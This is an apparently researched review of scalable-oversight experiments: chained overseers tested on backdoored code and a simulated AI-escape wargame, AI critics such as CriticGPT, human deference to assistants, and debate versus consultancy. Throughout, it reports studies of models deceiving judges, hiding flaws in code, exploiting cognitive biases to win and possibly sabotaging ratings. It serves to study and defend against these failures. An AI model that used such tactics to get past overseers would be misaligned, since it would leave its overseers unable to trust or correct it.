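The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a particular game to stay flat until models were capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off when models could improve no further. Skill at a simple counting game that models could master followed this pattern.

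In a chain of overseers, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Whether intermediate models help depends on whether the overseer or the model it oversees has the advantage when the two are equally capable.

Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the opponent is 400 points ahead. If the game is fair between equals, the overseer succeeds directly 9 per cent of the time. Adding an intermediate model 200 points ahead of the overseer lowers this to 6 per cent, because both steps must succeed and each has a 24 per cent chance. If the game instead gives the overseer an 800-point advantage over an equal opponent, and the opponent is 1,000 points ahead, direct oversight succeeds 24 per cent of the time and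 a chain of six links succeeds 86 per cent of the time. By this model, developers should look for forms of oversight that strongly favour the overseer before they build long chains.

None of the four games gave the overseer enough of an advantage. The table shows the estimated success of the best chain when the final opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
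|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for different ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a program with a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so the much better figure for debate is not directly comparable with the others. The estimates fall further for stronger opponents, except in debate, where they approach 50 per cent.

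Some details are more encouraging. Better judges did better at debate, and more capable debaters did not win more often. In the code game, more capable models succeeded more often at planting flaws, but only because more of their altered programs worked. Among the working programs, overseers were no worse at spotting flaws hidden by stronger models.

Engels and colleagues tested only individual links, and calculated the success of whole chains by assuming the links are independent. In a real chain, a compromised overseer might deliberately approve a compromised successor, or a later overseer might catch an earlier mistake. The opponents were also ordinary models that were told to behave badly but not trained to defeat the overseer.

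The experiments also left out most of what amplification is supposed to add. The induction depends on a team of copies being more capable than the system it judges, but in most of these games a single weaker model faced a stronger one. Mafia came closest to using a team, because five copies of the overseer's model played the villagers, but they were looking for an enemy, not dividing a question among themselves. To apply the method of Engels and colleagues to iterated amplification, researchers would have to measure how many points an overseer gains from its copies on a task such as finding hidden flaws, and compare that gain with the next system's lead.

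## Whether judges check a critic's claims or defer to them

When Shi and colleagues gave people questions that a model had already split up and largely answered, people mostly reviewed the model's conclusions instead of reaching their own. The same can happen with the simplest kind of AI help, where one critic comments on a piece of work and one judge decides whether to approve it.

A judge who checks the critic's claims and one who defers to the critic may give the same verdicts as long as the critic is right. The most useful experiments therefore report how well judges do when the critic is right separately from how well they do when it is wrong.

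### Early experiments

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to summarise texts and to criticise summaries. People then listed every fault they could find in a summary, with or without eight criticisms from the model. Those with help listed about 50 per cent more. To see whether the faults were real, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People with help found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without help. The writers considered 71 per cent of the criticisms from people with help valid, and 73 per cent of those from people without help.

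Help therefore made people less likely to pass a bad summary, and they did not accept a larger share of poor criticisms. The effect of help on good summaries is less clear. People found fault with 78 per cent of the model's own summaries with help and 54 per cent without it, but nobody knew how many of those summaries were flawed. A critic that complained about everything would lower the pass rate for sound steps as well as unsound ones.

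The same team measured the gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can point out, which Leike found worrying. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used the criticisms it wrote, counting only those that a person accepted as valid and ranking them by severity. In summarisation, choosing by score gave better answers than choosing by criticism, by about the same margin for small and large models. In simple addition and reading comprehension, choosing by criticism gave better answers.

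A model may also detect that an answer is weak without being able to identify the flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor. An engineer using such a critic would get either no objection or a warning without reasons, which she could not check.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people without specialist knowledge question an Anthropic chatbot as much as they liked. One group answered exam questions on many subjects, and the other answered questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

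| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Some people checked what the model told them. For the story, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and looked it up. For the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that the model could not adjust its replies to fit earlier ones. Others accepted confident false claims from the model. The study had only four people's results for each task, and the researchers revealed the correct answer after every question.

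Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They also found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Much of the gain could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy does better than either the person or the model alone, but only while people know some answers that the model gets wrong.

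Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on medicine, law and the invented language Lojban, where most people had little knowledge to contribute. They chose questions so that the model was right on exactly 75 per cent of them. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Reading arguments for both answers first made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

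In 72 conversations, people got the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives consistently.

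Outside research did not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online after reading the model's answer. They became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up but did no better than the rest.

### CriticGPT and its reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic on a more realistic task, finding faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and ranked criticisms by usefulness. The researchers used those rankings to train the critic, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 called CriticGPT.

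The critic caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But it also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

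In another condition, contractors started from a review written by CriticGPT. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of contractors working alone.

The deletions are good evidence that the contractors checked at least some of the comments, which a reviewer can do by running the code. Some invented bugs remained, so the contractors either did not check everything or could not always tell that a bug was invented. They mostly removed false claims from the critic's work and rarely found what it had missed.

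OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. When a second contractor rated such examples without a critic, this happened 6 per cent of the time. Some of the difference must come from selection, because the 24 per cent covers only examples in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Contractors may also have agreed with criticisms they could not judge, and the comparison cannot separate those cases from ones in which the critic revealed a real error.

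### A weak judge and a stronger critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested language models as judges of stronger language models. The stronger model, as proposer, answered a question and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison case, called consultancy, the judge read only the proposer's arguments. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, unlike in debates with assigned sides.

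The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could check whether every verdict was correct because each task had tests or an answer key.

Because plain accuracy can reward leniency, they calculated a separate score for each of the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect":

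F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the answers the judge called wrong that were wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the judge identified. If 70 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

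The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The table compares full debate with consultancy, and its checking rates cover only correct verdicts.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
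| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, possibly chance | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, possibly chance | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the size of the effect depends on the wording.

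In the three pairs that gained, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic helped by giving judges something specific to examine, such as an input that made a program fail or a grid square that did not fit the rule. Further exchanges between the proposer and critic added nothing. Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

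Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and when the judge also checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written.

The first condition is that the critic's ability must exceed the judge's. This is stricter than the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, but this did not predict whether the judge would gain.

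The effect of the second condition is harder to establish. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the pairs that gained, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, as would happen if the judge had copied the critic's verdicts. The transcripts are the main evidence that the judge did not copy them, but the checking rates drawn from the transcripts leave out the judge's wrong verdicts. A more revealing measure would be how often the judge checked and overruled a critic that was wrong. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of bad answers, which a judge who investigates only objections is unlikely to catch.

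The endorsability ceiling rises only if the judge also approves more good answers, and the puzzle results suggest how help could do that. The proposer's explanation led judges to accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones, much as the fluent assistant did with the engineer. Adding a critic removed many of the wrong approvals while keeping the correct ones. Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers when it saw them alone, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

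### When the assistant is wrong

Studies with human judges have tested more directly what happens when an assistant makes mistakes. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine ways of displaying an AI fact-checker's work on sentences where the AI had low confidence. Without help, raters correctly judged 71.3 per cent of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5 per cent of those it got wrong.

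Seeing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy to about 86 per cent where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Across all the sentences, this display made no significant difference. Seeing only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right and left it about the same, at 64.0 per cent, where the AI was wrong. This was the only display that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong.

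The quotations stopped helping once raters had practice. By then, the accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than if they had worked alone.

Shi and colleagues tested another form of help, in which a model suggested three answers with a short reason for each. People with the suggestions were much less likely to be right on questions that the same model got wrong when tested separately.

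A simple calculation shows how much deference would produce such results. Suppose people would be right with probability p on their own, and adopt the model's answer in a share k of cases. Then

accuracy where the model is wrong = p × (1 − k)

accuracy where the model is right = p + k × (1 − p).

If people could tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, k would be much larger where the model was right.

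| Help | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where it was right | k where it was wrong | k where it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% | 44% | 31% |
| A split question (Shi and colleagues) | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% | 40% | 51% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 61.5% → 64.0% | 71.3% → 79.3% | None | 28% |

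People seemed to adopt the model's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones, except when they saw only search results and quotations. This estimate is rough, since the answers the model gave when tested alone sometimes differed from its suggestions, partly because on some questions it could search the web only in that test. The comparisons also do not establish cause and effect.

Shi and colleagues found the same problem when people chose among the suggestions. When the model's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time in a test of spotting lies by AI models. They did not know which answer the model favoured.

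People with three suggestions approved about 19 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with about 15 per cent for people with split questions and 10 per cent for people working alone. The people with three suggestions also approved more of the safe plans, as one would expect if they were deferring to a model that tends to approve.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a milder pattern with two suggested answers. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, help raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But simply deferring would have lowered people's accuracy where the model was wrong, and their accuracy there did not fall, so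 the result shows only that the help rarely enabled them to correct the model.

Most participants in these studies were lay people working online. An engineer who reviews ribs every day might be better at resisting bad advice, but she would also be more used to trusting a critic that is usually right.

### What is left for the person

A person with an AI assistant often does no better than the assistant alone. Reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and in experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned the model were no more accurate than the model alone. If developers want only the verdict that is most often right, they may do better to use the critic's.

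Another option is to have people judge only the cases on which the model is least confident. Jain and colleagues asked their AI fact-checker about each sentence 50 times and used the level of agreement among its answers to measure its confidence. People rated the 280 of 1,918 sentences with the lowest confidence, and the AI rated the rest. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when people could also see search results and quotations. Practice may explain part of the second gain, because practised raters without help later brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent.

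These figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences that no person saw. With the best help, the combined system still made about 169 mistakes. Nearly three-quarters of these were cases in which the AI was confidently wrong, and better help for the person cannot correct them because she never sees them.

Other tasks have given smaller gains. Xu and colleagues found that people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Dividing the work by confidence improved accuracy by 0.4 points, too little for their experiment to detect reliably. In the safety-related tasks of Shi and colleagues, unassisted people were right where the model was wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 per cent. They looked for the best way of choosing in each of 260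 combinations of data, confidence measure and help. On average, the best ways they found were 0.3 points worse than using the better of the person or the model throughout.

The model's confidence was least useful for spotting deception, where oversight matters most. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, it predicted the model's mistakes no better than chance. A critic that is sure a dishonest step is harmless would never refer it to a person. Help can also fail on such questions because of how the model divides them. In one test, the model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of them about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

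There are still reasons to keep a person involved, even if the critic is more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two models' mistakes overlapped with each other. Jain and colleagues argue that a team whose members have different weaknesses may be harder for a system in training to exploit, that people have the final word on what they value, and that an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Except for the point about values, these reasons depend on the person's judgment staying independent of the model's, and several kinds of help made it less independent.

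An engineer might therefore be most useful as a check on the critic. She could thoroughly judge a random sample of ribs, including some that the critic had rated sound with high confidence, and compare her verdicts with the critic's. This would show how often they disagree, and further tests on the ribs they disagree about could show which verdict was right. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgment before showing them any advice, although they did not test this. That order matters here because seeing the critic's verdict first would make the engineer more likely to repeat the mistakes she is trying to count.

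## Two opposed assistants or one

An engineer who wants help judging the lopsided rib can question one AI assistant or have two argue against each other. One assistant costs less to run and is easier to follow. But if she can't check what it tells her, it will improve her verdicts only if it knows more about ribs than she does and honestly reports what it knows. Two assistants don't have to be honest by nature, but they need opposed incentives and enough ability to find each other's mistakes, and she has to be able to tell which has the better case.

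### What one untrusted assistant can prove

Debate uses two systems because the classical methods for checking one untrusted machine fail when the right answer depends on human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that adding a second system requires assuming that the two models have equal abilities, that both have the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They asked what a single untrusted model could still prove.

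Their main answer covers robust claims, which survive a small share of wrong judgments, as stable arguments do in debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company approves a rib when at least 600 of 1,000 small judgments about it are favourable, and that only 500 really are. A lying assistant has to misreport at least 100 of them to get the rib approved. If the engineer picks judgments at random and makes each one herself, her chance of missing every lie after k checks is at most 0.9^k. After 44 checks it is below 1 per cent, and she has not needed a second assistant.

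The full protocols are more complicated because some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, so an assistant that altered a few early answers could also change which questions came later. Chen and colleagues therefore require the assistant to send a short mathematical summary of its answers at the start and then prove that whatever it reveals later matches the summary. They also cover sources of answers that have a strict algebraic form, but this case is more useful for checking claims against a database than for human judgment.

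*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method, which relies on the people checking an AI model also controlling the computer it runs on. They can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Cross-examination in debate uses fresh copies of the model for the same reason. In a small test, a program that recognises handwritten digits replaced the human judge. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgments to verify computations that used up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that rewinding does not reset.

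Chen and colleagues note that no method of this sort can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer. For example, one wrong figure ruins the argument about the cracked bracket. Random checks would probably miss that figure, but a rival assistant that has done the calculation can point it out. A second assistant therefore adds most when one error can ruin an argument and the assistant can find that error.

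These results treat human judgment as the definition of a correct answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead study a person who does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything the schedule must satisfy, picks a requirement at random, and compares the records the system cites with the originals. If a correctly performed check exposes a false claim with probability r, and she performs checks correctly with probability c, then

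chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × r.

She rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it after enough passes. Nothing else the system writes counts as evidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule limits her chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the system uses. But each extra check gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The table assumes that she performs 95 per cent of checks correctly, wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim, and always receives adequate answers from an honest system.

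| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Passes she needs | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 77% |
| 25% | 12 | 54% |
| 10% | 31 | 20% |

One untrusted assistant is therefore enough when the engineer has a few strong tests. If her tests are weak, she will either approve bad ribs or reject most of the good ones. For many questions about a design or a research plan, nobody knows how likely a test is to expose a false claim, and the method needs that probability. Zhang and colleagues used language models in both roles when they tested a related procedure, so the experiment does not show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

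### Ten points in favour of debate

Most experiments have used questions without such tests and compared debate with consultancy. In the usual form of consultancy, researchers randomly assign one expert a right or wrong answer to defend. The judge can question the expert but hears from nobody else.

Early tests of debate did not show a benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people 90 seconds with a long science-fiction story and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Quotations from the story helped, but written arguments for the two answers did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment, and again found no benefit.

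*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations that software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the students with language models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as both debaters and judges, and added questions about mathematics, coding, logic and images.

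| Study | Debaters | Could the judge see the source? | With debate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People | For 90 seconds | No clear gain | Quotations alone did best |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | For up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations alone |
| Michael and colleagues | People | No | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
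| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Language models | No | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% without help |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Language models | No | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% without help |
| Kenton and colleagues, model judges | Language models | On some tasks | Better than consultancy on every task | Mixed against judges working alone, unless the source was hidden |

Judges' mistakes in the study by Michael and colleagues help explain the gap. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could show that evidence. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed something useful in the story. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which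 may be why consultancy did as well as debate when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74 per cent of the time when it defended a right one.

Michael and colleagues expected more skilful experts to make debate better and consultancy worse. To make the AI experts more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. As predicted, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is the best evidence for using two assistants, because AI systems are likely to become more persuasive whichever arrangement people choose.

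The evidence is weaker for problems in which the judge can already see everything. When the source is hidden, debaters help partly by quoting the right passages, which a judge can check. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only quotations that software had verified. This kind of help would suit an engineer who has no time to read 3,000 pages of test records. But the engineer judging the lopsided rib has the drawings in front of her and can't see how the rib carries the load. For this reason, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding information from judges is a poor substitute for using experts who are more capable than the judges.

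### Roger's objection to the comparison

Consultancy may also be a weak baseline for evaluating debate, because a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is less useful than an ordinary assistant, which normally chooses what to recommend. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposes letting the consultant choose its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. People would then take its choice as the answer.

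Suppose an argument for the true answer convinces the engineer 80 per cent of the time and an argument for a false one convinces her 40 per cent of the time. If the researchers choose the side at random, her verdict is right 70 per cent of the time. A consultant that chooses its own side and earns reward by convincing her does better by defending the true answer, even if it would rather deceive her, and its choice is then right every time. Roger adds that letting the consultant choose can work better than debate when judges are erratic. The verdict in a single debate may depend on which of two arguments happened to impress her, whereas a consultant learns over many questions which side usually convinces her.

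The method depends on the truth being more convincing than falsehood. If a false case about a rib convinced her 60 per cent of the time and a true one 50 per cent, the consultant would always defend the falsehood. In the discussion below the post, one critic doubted that non-experts could tell truth from lies when they hear only one expert. An AI system could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw either alone might accept it, but if she saw both she could accept only one. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable systems, because the exchange between arguments often matters. He thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

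In another reply, a researcher who had used consultancy as a baseline said that assigning sides at random was a way to measure how much a judge learns from each arrangement. If a consultant were right 90 per cent of the time, a judge could score 90 per cent by always agreeing with it, without learning anything. Debaters could also choose their sides, with one defending the answer the model thinks most likely to win and the other defending the next most likely.

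Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend. The wrong answer convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy, but overall accuracy was somewhat higher with a consultant, since a judge does well by agreeing with a strong model that is usually right. An open consultant is therefore a strong choice for an engineer who wants the highest average score from a model she has no reason to suspect, but an opponent is more useful if she is worried about the cases in which the model is wrong. Elasky and colleagues also let their models choose which answer to defend, so their experiments avoid Roger's complaint.

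### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges usually already have opinions about a question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct people who started out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Roughly half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with research.

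Participants chose the statement they thought was true, saw a debate or talked to a consultant, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. Some participants also discussed the question afterwards with other people or with two AI models.

| Arrangement | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
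|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

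Only the gains from a single debate and from the two forms of voting were statistically reliable. The groups began at different levels, and people in the debate group started so far below 50 per cent that they would have gained almost nine points just by dropping their beliefs and guessing. With roughly 100 people in each group, the difference between 57.6 per cent after debate and 48.8 per cent after consultancy could be chance. The clearest finding is that debate, unlike consultancy, moved people towards the truth on average. An engineer whose verdicts were right 57.6 per cent of the time would still need other evidence before approving a rib.

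After a debate, people were more often right when they were confident. Accuracy was 61.3 per cent across all judgments and 74.0 per cent across those in which people were at least 75 per cent confident. An overseer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but she would discard the rest, perhaps including those on the hardest questions.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no beliefs beforehand, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be chance, and a small open model called Gemma fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief, debate strengthened that belief, making the model slightly more accurate if the belief was true and less accurate if it was false. Developers who use a weaker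 model as the judge in training, because people are slow and expensive, can't assume that it will correct itself as the human participants did.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied beliefs that people hold more strongly. Judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but mainstream judges benefited more. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did. Sceptical judges changed their beliefs in much the same way under both. Like the results of Carro and colleagues, these favour debate, but they suggest that it helps people least when their starting beliefs are furthest from the evidence.

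### Persuasion that has nothing to do with the truth

Debate works only if a judge responds more to good reasons than to good presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Without changing the evidence in the story, they rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical arguments. Among 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used this style, whether or not it was right.

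The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge and had moved none the other way, so 8.6 points does not measure the effect of average rhetoric. But a debater trained to win would also look for a style that works. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, since the style favoured neither truth nor falsehood, and the judge would be left weighing the arguments with more noise around them. A single assistant has no opponent whose rhetoric could offset its own.

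In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong one persuader can be. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems or human persuaders tried to change participants' views on political questions or persuade them to donate to charity. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. Coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI about 294, and the gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and speed.

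The experiments were about political opinions, so they do not show whether AI would persuade an engineer of false claims about ribs. But they suggest that much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from giving people more information than they can weigh. Limiting how much an assistant can write may therefore protect a judge. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues allowed even less, so their judges may have had more protection than they would with an assistant that has no limit. However, some sound arguments are too long to fit within a strict limit.

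### Adding more judges

A system in training can learn what wins a judge's approval instead of what is true, a problem called judge hacking. In theoretical work, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They proposed diverse juries as a remedy, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on others with different backgrounds. Carro and colleagues set out to test this work.

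If three judges are each right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three judges vote independently and each is right 57.6 per cent of the time, the figure for individual judges after a debate, the majority would be right 61 per cent of the time. Before the debate, individual judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time, and a majority would be right only 37 per cent of the time, so voting would help only after the debate. This fits the large gains from voting that Carro and colleagues found, although they calculated the votes from verdicts people had already given instead of running a separate experiment.

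People were no more accurate after discussing a debate with one another than they had been straight after it. Panels of identical AI models did worse when the researchers made them reach a consensus. In these panels, when there were three members, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer gave it up 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and the accuracy of seven-member panels rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during discussion.

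Jurors judging the engineer's ribs should therefore vote before they confer. They should not all have the same training, or they may share her blind spot about cracks in cold air. More judges cost more, and Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven members.

### Assistants that may change their minds

Debaters have to defend their answers even after they see that those answers are wrong. Jiang and colleagues replaced debate with a procedure taken from human mediation. Two models that disagree about a question look for the point on which their disagreement depends, exchange evidence about it, and can then keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

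The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The judges were right 19.6 per cent of the time alone, 49.2 per cent after a debate, and 62.1 per cent after the models had tried to resolve their disagreement. When the models wrote separate cases for their answers without reading each other's arguments, the judges were right 57.0 per cent of the time, so on these questions debate helped them less than separate cases did.

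The two models in effect decided the questions, so the improvement does not come from better judging. They reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If she had known which model in each pair was stronger, she could have done slightly better by always following it, since it was right on 64.6 per cent of the questions. The method requires the judge to trust the assistants almost completely. Jiang and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer and the judge sees no dispute.

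The best arrangement also depended on the judge's ability. For one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with collaboration than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Judges who can follow an argument learn from hearing both sides defend themselves, but those who can't have to rely on the assistants either way, and they get a better answer from assistants that are free to concede.

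### What two rivals may have in common

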